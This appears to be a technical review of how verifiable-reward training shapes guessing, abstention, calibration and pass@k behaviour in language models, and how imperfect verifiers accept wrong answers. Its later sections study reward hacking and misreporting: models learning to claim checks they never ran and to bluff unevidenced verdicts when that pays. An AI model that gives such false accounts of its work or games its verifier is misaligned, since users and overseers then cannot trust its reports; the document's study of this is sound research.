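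Their explanation starts from the fact that comparing each attempt with the group's average is algebraically equivalent to comparing the attempts in pairs. For each pair, take the gap between the model's confidence in the right attempt and in the wrong one. GRPO's objective is to increase the sum of these gaps, with no special weight for pairs in the wrong order, where the model is more confident in the wrong attempt. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 1, 1 and −0.5. The average gap is 0.5, and two of the pairs are in the right order. If training changes the gaps to 4, −0.5 and −0.5, the average doubles to 1, but only one pair is still in the right order.

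The algebra shows that GRPO doesn't prevent the AUC from falling, but it doesn't show that the AUC must fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the actual fall to overfitting on easy problems, which makes the model more confident in both its right and wrong attempts.

Their measure also compares attempts at one question, whereas a model deciding when to abstain has to compare different questions. Charts from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, cover many multiple-choice questions together. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was much poorer. That training relied largely on human preferences, so poorer calibration isn't specific to verifiable rewards.

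### What pretraining contributes

The main objection to blaming RLVR for guessing is that models already guess before it begins. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 92% afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Their main example is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that occur only once in a sample is roughly the share of further items from the same source that will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model will therefore face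 many questions about such people. Because it has learned to produce text like its training text, it will give dates for them too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

Their theorem shows that, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than the share of facts that appear once, minus a small allowance and a measure of how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays and 100 million training examples, the allowance is about 2 percentage points. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a perfectly calibrated model would make errors on at least 18% of birthday questions.

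The theorem applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. A model can avoid the limit if later training removes the calibration that pretraining produces. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes things up, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Pretraining therefore naturally produces false dates, which later training could in principle replace with abstentions.

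Pretraining explains why a model can produce a plausible wrong date, but not why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to abstain less while training on solvable maths problems. The theorem also doesn't cover the blackboard problem, where the model wasn't missing any fact from its training text and could have seen from the question that a condition was missing. The reward better explains why the model abstained less in these cases, and why later training failed to replace guesses with abstentions. In practice the two causes add up, because binary rewards strengthen a tendency to answer that pretraining has already created.

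### The reward or the missing questions

The maths problems in the experiment by Shi and colleagues all had answers. Abstention might have fallen because it earned nothing when the model was unsure, or because the model never saw a question on which "I don't know" was correct. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned 1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, and Qwen2.5-7B on 81% instead of 1%.

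This works only if the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. Suppose 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, the model's answers to solvable problems are right half the time, and it abstains equally often on both kinds. The solvable problems then push it towards answering with a combined strength of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the unanswerable ones push it towards abstaining with a strength of only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A model that treated all questions alike would therefore keep answering. The smallest of the four models came close to this, abstaining on just 4% of the unanswerable word problems when 10% of its training questions were unanswerable. Its abstention rate rose substantially only when that share reached 30%.

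The replacement shows that the choice of training questions matters, but it doesn't rule out the reward as a cause of lost abstention. The new questions also let "I don't know" earn a point for the first time, so the experiment changed both the training data and the reward for abstaining. That reward applied only to questions that have no answer. When a question had an answer the model didn't know, guessing still had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

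Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the other direction. Their model abstained on 51.9% of unanswerable questions after learning from worked examples alone, and on 68.1% after further training with GRPO. A version trained without unanswerable questions abstained on 4.4%. But that version lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question, which made abstaining worse than a wrong answer. This is harsher than binary grading, so the result may overstate how much binary rewards reduce abstention. If this version's worked examples also lacked unanswerable questions, part of the gap would have arisen before GRPO began.

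Bottman and Oblomkov isolated the effect of the reward by training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the same set of about 7,500 primary-school maths problems, all of them solvable, and varying only the error penalty. With a penalty of about 0.6, the model abstained on 1% of test problems in one run and 3% in the other. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs. Changing the reward was therefore enough to move abstention from one extreme to the other. At the high penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, where answering would probably still have earned more reward than abstaining. This looks like the same spillover in reverse, with abstention spreading to problems the model could solve.

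These runs can't show that binary rewards remove abstention, because the model initially abstained on only 2% of problems and the lowest penalty was still above zero. A stricter test would start with a model that abstains often and use binary rewards to train one copy on the same solvable problems alone and another on those problems mixed with unanswerable questions, for which every response earns zero. If this account is right, abstention should fall in both copies, because the unanswerable questions would produce no updates that preserve it.

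## What changes when training rewards the best of k attempts

The training described in the previous section scores each attempt separately, so it raises pass@1. A developer who plans to run k attempts and keep one that passes may prefer to train for pass@k directly, and several methods now do this. A failed guess carries no penalty when only the best attempt counts, so on any one task this training favours guessing over abstaining in the same way as ordinary binary rewards. But it gives far more weight to tasks that the model rarely solves, which are the tasks on which a cautious model would abstain.

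### Scoring attempts in sets

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, start with a simple method that divides a model's attempts at a task into sets of k. A set earns 1 if it contains a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, and every attempt receives the advantage of its set. This is noisy, because an "I don't know" becomes more likely if it shares a set with a correct answer and less likely if it doesn't. They remove the noise by deriving an exact formula for the average over every possible set of k attempts.

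The group of eight attempts in the previous section had two correct, four wrong and two abstaining. With k = 4, these attempts form 70 sets of four. Fifteen sets contain no correct attempt, so the other 55 succeed and the average reward is 55/70, or 0.786. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.410. A successful set therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.786)/0.410, or 0.52, and a failing set has −0.786/0.410, or about −1.91.

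Each attempt belongs to 35 of the 70 sets. If an attempt is correct, all 35 of its sets succeed, so its average advantage is +0.52. For any other attempt, 25 sets succeed and 10 fail, so its average advantage is (25 × 0.52 − 10 × 1.91)/35, or −0.17.

In general, suppose that M of the N attempts are not correct. Let f = C(M, k)/C(N, k) be the share of all sets that fail, and g = C(M − 1, k − 1)/C(N − 1, k − 1) the share that fail among the sets containing one particular incorrect attempt. The advantage is then

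√(f/(1 − f)) for a correct attempt, and (f − g)/√(f(1 − f)) for any other.

The formula has no separate term for abstentions. In the example, the four wrong attempts and the two abstentions all receive −0.17.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Pass@1 training: correct / other | Pass@4 training: correct / other | Size of pass@4 update relative to pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 38% |
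| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 | 30% |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.28 / −0.17 | 21% |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 | 12% |
| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 0 / 0 | 0% |

If five or more attempts are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct attempt. All sets then earn the same reward, so the task has no effect on the model.

### The same choice on any one task

In each row of the table, pass@4 training shrinks both advantages by the same factor. It must, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and take only two values, one for correct attempts and one for the rest. Rewarding sets can therefore change the size of the update but not its direction. In the example, the six attempts that answer have a total advantage of +1.15 under pass@1 training and +0.35 under pass@4 training, while the two abstentions total −1.15 and −0.35, so both kinds of training make the model more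 likely to answer.

The slope of the pass@k formula, k(1 − p)^(k−1), leads to the same conclusion. On any one task, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by this slope, which is never negative. Chen, Raventós and colleagues state as a lemma that, on a single problem, raising pass@k for one value of k never lowers it for another.

Guessing can still get a higher reward than abstaining when a training formula gives abstentions a positive reward. *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, by Walder and Karkhanis, gives each correct attempt a reward of k/n, where n is the number of attempts in the group. An incorrect attempt, including an "I don't know", gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 other attempts, drawn at random from the group, include a correct one. With two correct attempts out of eight and k = 4, a correct attempt gets 0.5, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" each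 get 0.36. Replacing the "I don't know" with a guess would raise the reward to 0.5 if the guess were right and leave it unchanged if the guess were wrong.

Crediting incorrect attempts isn't useful by itself, either. Chen, Qin and colleagues tried ordinary training in which they counted 10%, 30% or 50% of the incorrect attempts as correct. Both pass@1 and pass@k fell, and they fell further as the share grew.

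### More effort on unlikely successes

Pass@k training does change how much each task matters relative to the others. Consider a simple model with two outcomes, correct with probability p and incorrect otherwise, and suppose that training adjusts the log-odds of being correct. A small increase in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. Multiplying by the slope of pass@k gives a push of

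k · p · (1 − p)^k.

With k = 1, the push is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. For any k, setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = kp, so the push peaks at p = 1/(k + 1). With k = 8, the push is about 0.35 for a task the model solves one time in nine and only 0.016 for a task it solves half the time. Under pass@1 training, the same two tasks have pushes of 0.10 and 0.25.

Chen, Qin and colleagues find a similar shift when they add up the absolute advantages of 32 attempts. Under pass@1 training, the total peaks when half the attempts are correct. They place the peak for pass@8 training at 25%, although their formulas give 25% for k = 4 and about 13% for k = 8. The size of the updates matters less than where they peak, because a developer can compensate for smaller updates with a larger learning rate (the setting that scales every update). In their maze experiments, training slowed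 as k rose from 4 to 16, but quadrupling the learning rate made pass@8 training faster than pass@4 training had been.

The consequences for abstention are an inference from these formulas. As in the previous section, let h be the chance that the model answers and a the chance that an answer is correct, so that p = ha. The push towards answering is then proportional to

k(1 − ha)^(k−1) · h(1 − h)a.

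Take the earlier pair of questions, which a model answers with 80% and 1% accuracy, and suppose that it abstains half the time on both. With a single attempt, the push towards answering is 80 times as strong on the first question as on the second. With k = 8, it is only about 2.3 times as strong on the first. With k = 16, it is about 25 times as strong on the second, where 99% of the model's answers are wrong. If errors carry a penalty of 1, a model with a single attempt should answer only the first question.

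The last row of the table suggests that pass@k training could also preserve needless abstentions on questions that the model can answer, even though it could remove useful ones on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of eight and abstains the other three times, pass@4 training doesn't change its behavior, whereas pass@1 training would teach it to answer.

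No published study appears to have measured abstention under pass@k training. The experiments in this section measure success rates, and some also measure how varied the attempts are. To test the effect on abstention directly, researchers could take a model that abstains often, train one copy with k = 1 and another with k = 8 on the same tasks, and compare how often each abstains on easy and hard questions. The formulas predict that the k = 8 copy would lose relatively more of its abstentions on the hard questions.

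That prediction doesn't extend to tasks on which the model never succeeds. If no attempt in a group is correct, every attempt gets an advantage of zero whatever the value of k, so a model that always abstains on a task gets no direct push to start guessing. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *POPE*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and maths problems that the model almost never solved, even in many attempts. Pass@k training didn't enable the model to solve more of these problems, and larger values of k did worse than pass@1 training. They conclude that pass@k training mainly stops a model from concentrating further on problems it can already solve. A new guessing habit is therefore most likely on questions that the model has a low but real chance of answering correctly.

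MaxRL, a method by Tajwar and colleagues (2026), goes further in the same direction by maximising the logarithm of p instead of p itself. Its gradient is the sum of the pass@k gradients for every k, each divided by k. This sum equals the gradient of p weighted by 1/p, so the push in the two-outcome model is 1 − p, which is greatest where success is rarest. In practice, the weight cannot exceed the number of attempts in a group. Ramasubramanian and colleagues, who discuss MaxRL, extend the idea to rewards between 0 and 1 with their own method, TailRL. With TailRL, models that initially succeeded 0.01% of the time learned to navigate mazes, while methods that maximise the average reward failed.

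### What single attempts lose

Walder and Karkhanis trained open models with different values of k and tested them on new problems. For maths, they used competition problems. For programming, they trained on one set of short Python tasks and tested on HumanEval. The table shows success rates after training with k = 1 and k = 8.

| Model and subject | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@8, trained with k = 1 | pass@8, trained with k = 8 |
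|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, maths | 22.2% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 51.2% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Pass@1 is lower in all four cases, by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and pass@8 is higher by 3.6 to 10.5. The standard errors over three runs are below one point, and the drops in pass@1 are unlikely to be due to chance because they occur in every case.

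The losses are puzzling at first because pass@k and pass@1 rise together on each task. Barakat and colleagues attribute the losses to "prompt interference". All tasks share the same weights, so an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another.

For example, suppose a model has a 90% success rate on each of nine easy problems and 5% on one hard problem. Suppose also that an update would raise its success rate on the hard problem by one percentage point and lower it on each easy problem by half a point. Average pass@1 would fall by 0.35 points, but average pass@8 would rise by about 0.56 points. This is because pass@8 changes by about 5.6 points for each one-point change in the success rate on the hard problem, and by almost nothing on the easy ones. Pass@8 training would therefore favour this update, while pass@1 training would favour the opposite one.

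To detect such conflicts, Barakat and colleagues give each problem an agreement score, which is the inner product of its pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all problems. A negative score means that improving on this problem tends to lower average pass@1. They prove that the inner product of the average pass@k and pass@1 gradients equals the average of k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the agreement score. If this inner product is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient will raise pass@k but lower pass@1. This can happen only if pass@k training gives the problems with negative scores enough weight to outweigh the rest. A larger k makes the conflict more likely if those problems are the hardest, but they acknowledge that this isn't always true.

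In tests on competition maths problems, the average agreement scores of two reasoning models changed from positive to negative when the problems were given pass@k weights. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, the test compared 86 problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time with 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. Its average score was 0.0028 when every problem counted equally and −0.0011 with the pass@k weights. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version showed the same reversal, even though only 29 of its 656 problems were hard. These tests left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the gradients of the model's final hidden layer, so they show that a conflict can arise but not how common it is in ordinary training.

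A full training experiment gives stronger evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs, each with 2,000 maths problems, and tested it on 500 others. After 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also tracked the cosine between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposed. It started at 0.03, was negative by step 125 and reached −0.25 at the end, as their explanation predicts. The experiment lacks a matching run with k = 1, so further training of any kind might have caused part of the drop in pass@1.

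Training for pass@k doesn't always lower single-attempt accuracy. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles, Walder and Karkhanis found that pass@1 training barely progressed. Gemma2-9B reached a pass@1 of 27% after training with k = 8, compared with 2% with k = 1, and Llama 3.1-8B reached 30%, compared with 3%. When successes are rare, giving more weight to each one can also improve single-attempt accuracy more than pass@1 training does.

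Chen, Qin and colleagues report mixed results on logic and number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@1 of 12.9% after pass@1 training and 17.9% after pass@k training. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 45.2% and 44.5%, respectively. The larger model already scored much higher than the smaller one after pass@1 training, so it may have had less to gain from concentrating on hard puzzles.

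A developer can also change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards, which kept most of the improvement on multiple attempts without lowering pass@1. When Chen, Qin and colleagues added a round of pass@1 training after pass@k training, pass@1 rose from 17.9% to 30.8% for the smaller Qwen model and from 44.5% to 46.8% for the larger one. The extra training may account for some of those gains. Ending with k = 1 recovers accuracy but doesn't encourage abstention, because "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer in both stages.

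### Keeping the attempts varied

The argument for pass@k training is that it can stop a model from repeating the same wrong answer. In February 2025, Chen, Raventós and colleagues studied an early version that trained models to imitate reference answers instead of using reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual objective with one that raises the probability of producing the reference answer at least once in N attempts. With N = 256, Llama-3-8B's confidence in its top answer grew much less than in the ordinary training described earlier, and larger values of N limited that confidence more strictly.

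They traced much of the overconfidence to easy problems. Early in training, practice on problems of every difficulty improved the model's results when it had many attempts. But near the end of the first pass through the data, further training on the easiest problems made those results worse. Pass@k training avoids much of this decline by training the model less on problems it can already solve.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, confirm the trade-off with another model. For imitation training, they multiply the usual update by

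Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the probability of the reference answer. This factor is close to 1 when p is tiny and falls quickly as p grows. With N = 64, an answer with a probability of 1% keeps 72% of its usual weight, and one with a probability of 5% keeps only 13%. In this form, the method doesn't amplify hard problems but instead damps the others.

They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on maths answers with the usual objective, then continued with either that objective or the new one. Training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The 2.3-point drop in pass@1 is not much larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points, but pass@1 fell steadily as the number of attempts used in training rose from 4 to 16 to 64, which is consistent with a real decline.

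Chen, Qin and colleagues measured how varied a model's wrong answers were during reinforcement learning on mazes. The share of distinct answers among the incorrect attempts stayed level under pass@1 training, while pass@k training made the wrong answers more varied. On other puzzles, they measured entropy, which is low when the model nearly always chooses the same next token and high when it spreads its choices. Entropy fell to a low value under pass@1 training but stayed fairly high under pass@k training, where it began to rise after about 200 steps.

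Pass@k training can increase variety even though it only rescales the update on each task, because the model can't tell some tasks apart. In the earlier example, the three candidate dates were right on 60, 30 and 10 of 100 similar questions. At the mix of dates that is best for four attempts, the slopes of pass@4 with respect to the probability of the right date are about 0.47, 0.95 and 2.8 for the three groups of questions. Multiplied by 60, 30 and 10, they come to roughly 28 each, so the groups affect the update equally and the model keeps giving all three dates. Under pass@1 training every slope is 1, so the group of 60 outweighs the others and the model moves towards always giving the top date.

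Pass@k training works only if it can identify correct answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, applied it without reference answers, treating the model's most common answer as correct. They used the standard deviation of response length as a proxy for variety. It stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true answers but fell to between 400 and 650 with the model's own labels, and pass@k later declined. Without true answers, training could not reliably reward unusual correct answers, and it kept reinforcing the answers the model already preferred.

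### Wider spread with the same wording

When a model varies its answers more, how often it gives each answer can move closer to that answer's chance of being right. If the most likely date has a 60% chance of being right, a model that always gives it overstates that chance by 40 percentage points. With the best mix for four attempts, the model gives that date 51% of the time, which is only 9 points too low. But calibration isn't the goal of pass@k training, and a large k can make the answers too varied. With the best mix for twenty attempts, the model gives the most likely date 36% of the time, which is 24 points too low.

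Chen, Raventós and colleagues show that the best policies are approximately calibrated in a weaker sense: an answer the model gives more often is at least as likely to be right. A program that samples many attempts could therefore use how often each answer appears to rank the answers and pick the most promising one, but it couldn't treat an answer's frequency as its chance of being right.

The verifier doesn't score stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on confidence. Grouping attempts into sets doesn't change this, since two attempts that give the same date have the same advantage for every k, however sure they sound. A model could therefore learn to vary its dates across attempts while sounding equally sure of all of them.

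Its wording might still drift during training, since all responses share the same weights, but the reward doesn't steer that drift towards honesty. To train stated confidence, a developer has to add a term to the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RLCR, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt that gives a wrong date with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, compared with 0.09 at 30%.

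## What happens where the verifier does not check

So far we have assumed a perfect verifier, like a registry that confirms a date only if it is right. Many real verifiers accept some wrong answers, because their tests are incomplete or because the judge is a language model. They also tend to check only part of a response, usually the final answer, and not the reasoning, the citations or the model's claims about the work it did. Wrong answers that pass the verifier reach the user, so abstaining regains some of its value. Training can also reward false claims in the unchecked parts of a response when the answer is correct.

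### Wrong answers that pass

In this section, let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is correct and passes with probability ap, and is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted attempts that are correct is therefore

ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and all pass. Of the 9,800 wrong attempts, 490 also pass. Only 29% of the 690 accepted attempts are correct, even though the verifier rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Screening tests for rare diseases have the same problem.

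Running more attempts doesn't improve this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a program that makes k independent attempts and delivers one of the accepted ones at random. Write s for ap + f(1 − p), the chance that an attempt passes. The chance of delivering a correct answer is then

(ap/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It doesn't depend on k, so it sets a ceiling on the product. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. The table uses the same numbers as before.

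| Attempts | Correct answer delivered, perfect verifier | Correct answer delivered, f = 0.05 | Wrong answer delivered, f = 0.05 | Nothing delivered, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 12.6% | 30.9% | 56.4% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 22.0% | 54.0% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 29.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |

False acceptance lowers the chance of a correct answer by about two percentage points with eight attempts and by almost 58 with a hundred. Iyengar proves that the loss is never more than k × f, so if k is small enough, the system delivers correct answers about as often as it would with a perfect verifier. But it also delivers wrong answers, all of which a perfect verifier would block. Even with a single attempt, the user is more than twice as likely to receive a wrong answer as a right one.

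For some real verifiers, f is much higher than 5%. Iyengar analysed published answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, with verdicts from eight language models acting as judges. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over nine such verdicts raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%. The extra votes didn't filter out the judges' errors because the judges tended to make the same ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

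Extra votes lower the ceiling if they multiply f by a larger factor than they multiply a. Here they multiplied f by 1.05 and a by 1.03, and the measured success rate barely moved. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

Another approach gives more weight to the better judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Weaver. It estimates how accurate each judge is, mostly from how the judges agree and disagree, and combines their scores accordingly. With Llama 3.3 70B generating the answers, Weaver reached an average success rate of 87.7% across several reasoning and maths tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. However, Iyengar found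 that the benefit depends on the subject. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score scored 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA it scored about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

Wrong programs can also pass unit tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that wrongly converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers. They found that wrong programs made up a larger share of the accepted ones for weaker models. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they made.

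Iyengar instead measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. But on a problem that the strong model solves 10% of the time, an f of 31% would make nearly three-quarters of its accepted programs wrong. A stronger model's wrong programs are presumably closer to correct ones, which makes them harder for a fixed set of tests to catch.

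These results come from older models. Iyengar's formula also assumes that attempts at a given task are independent. If a model keeps producing nearly the same wrong answer, the verifier will probably accept all the copies or none, and the formula will be inaccurate.

### When abstaining is worth something again

Suppose that a wrong answer loses L points only if it reaches the user. A guess then has an expected score of ap − Lf(1 − p), which is positive when

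p > Lf / (a + Lf).

Without a verifier, every answer reaches the user, so a and f are both 1 and the threshold is L/(1 + L), as in single-attempt use. With a perfect verifier, f is 0, so the threshold is also 0. With an imperfect verifier, the threshold falls in between. The table gives the probability of being right above which a guess beats abstaining, for a verifier that accepts every correct answer.

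| Error penalty L | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.5 | No verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

With a penalty of 1, a model that is right 2% of the time should abstain even if the verifier rejects 95% of wrong answers. A judge that accepts half of the wrong answers, as the judges on MATH-500 did, lowers the threshold for answering only modestly compared with a single attempt.

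If every attempt at a question has the same chance of being right, the threshold doesn't depend on how many attempts the program makes. More attempts raise the chance that something passes, which increases the expected gain if a single guess is worth making and the expected loss if it isn't.

The number of attempts does matter when a system makes the same number on easy and hard tasks alike. Take a penalty of 4, an f of 0.05, and two tasks that the model solves on 50% and 2% of attempts. The expected total is 0.22 points with one attempt at each task and 0.25 with two, but it falls slightly below zero with five. The verifier has nearly always accepted an answer to the easy task after the first few attempts, so further attempts mostly add false acceptances on the hard one. If the model abstained on the hard task, the total would keep rising towards 0.76 with more attempts.

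Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern with four models from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task, then gave 1 point for accepting a correct program, deducted a penalty for accepting a wrong one, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though computing time was treated as free. With a high enough penalty, the system did best by making no attempts. They note that the right penalty depends on the application. A subtle bug in security software, for example, may do harm that far outweighs the benefit of a working program.

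A guess can do harm even without a penalty, because a wrong answer that passes can displace a right one. Suppose one attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and a second, perhaps one whose calculation has broken down, has only a 1% chance. Suppose also that a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing (f = 0.05) and that the program chooses at random between accepted answers. If the second attempt abstains, the program delivers a correct answer 50% of the time. If it guesses, that rate falls to 49.25%. The second attempt should guess only if its chance of being right is above 2.5%. A program that delivers the stronger attempt whenever it passes avoids this loss.

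An imperfect verifier can also block correct answers. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar looked at an agent that made one attempt at each software problem. Submitting only the patches that a language-model verifier rated above 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. But this measure did not include the benefit of blocking wrong patches. With a large enough penalty for wrong patches, filtering could have scored higher than submitting every patch.

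False acceptance also changes what training rewards. With a perfect verifier, a question that no attempt solves has no direct effect on the model. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability f, an answer gets an average reward of f even when it can't be right, while an abstention still gets zero. Training can then directly remove abstention on questions that have no answer. Accuracy can still improve at the same time. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result by Rad and colleagues that a noisy verifier reverses learning only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

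### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

A verifier that compares only the final answer with a reference gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented steps. GRPO then makes the whole response more likely. If a model writes "I checked this numerically" without doing so and its answer is correct, the update also reinforces the false sentence. An attempt that gave the same answer and admitted it was unchecked would have received the same reward.

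False claims don't necessarily spread, because they also appear in failed attempts, which the update makes less likely. By the push formula described earlier, a habit becomes more common if attempts that show it are correct more often than other attempts at the same question. Suppose a model tends to claim that it checked its answer when its derivation has gone smoothly. Attempts with the claim might be right 40% of the time and those without it 30%. Training would then make the claim more common, even though the claim didn't make the answers right.

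Rewarding correct answers should usually improve the reasoning too, even when the verifier doesn't check it, because sound steps lead to the right answer more often than unsound ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) provides evidence for this using CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times, and the researchers also read many cases themselves.

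Before RLVR, the model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so its ordinary pass@k overstated how well it could solve the problems. After RLVR, its reasoning was consistently rigorous, and it scored well even when all of the judge's verdicts had to be favourable. Rewarding only the answer had therefore improved the reasoning, which the verifier did not check. However, the judge may have missed some errors, and the tests covered only maths. Wen and colleagues also say that their theory predicts better reasoning on the training problems but doesn't guarantee it on others.

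An answer is less closely tied to the work when a model can guess it. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a model, studied by Deng and colleagues, that judged whether code was correct and was rewarded for its verdict alone. It favoured the more common verdict without testing the code. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes how other researchers have responded to such problems by assessing the reasoning separately from the answer. But the assessor is often another language model, which brings back the problem of false acceptance.

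### Paying for a claim without evidence

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a more direct case, in which the unchecked claim itself earns a reward. Their models had to choose between an honest verdict, which earned a reward only if the model supplied evidence that passed a check, and a false one, which earned a smaller or larger reward without any evidence.

In the code task, the model saw a short Python function and a description of what it should do. Half of the functions were correct. The researchers had put a bug in the other half by making one small change, such as replacing n − 1 with n − 2. If the model reported a bug, it had to give an input that exposed it. A program then ran the function and a correct version on that input and compared the results. If the model called the function correct, it gave no evidence, since tests can't prove that a program is correct.

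Calling a function correct always earned b points, even when the function had a bug. Reporting a bug earned r points if the input exposed the bug and nothing otherwise.

The other task, mentioned earlier, was to decide whether a conclusion follows from facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. Suppose A and B are true, C follows from A and B together, and D follows from C. Then D is derivable. If D instead follows only from E, and nothing establishes E, then D is not derivable. A model could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that follows. A program could check both kinds of evidence.

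Bottman and Oblomkov nevertheless gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. This reproduced the weakness of the code task in a setting where they could generate as many problems as they needed and check every verdict. A valid proof earned 1 point, and a valid list for an underivable conclusion earned r.

When the bluff is available, it earns b every time. The honest verdict earns r only if the evidence passes. Let p be the chance that it does, so the honest verdict earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour honesty if pr is greater than b, or

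pr/b > 1.

Before reinforcement learning, one Datalog model's evidence passed 77% of the time. With b at 0.6, r had to exceed 0.78 for the model to stay honest. At r = 0.62, it gave the honest verdict on 85% of underivable problems after 20 training steps, 1% after 40 and none after 60. At r = 0.83, that rate dipped to 84% and then recovered to 94%. A model whose evidence passes less often needs a larger r.

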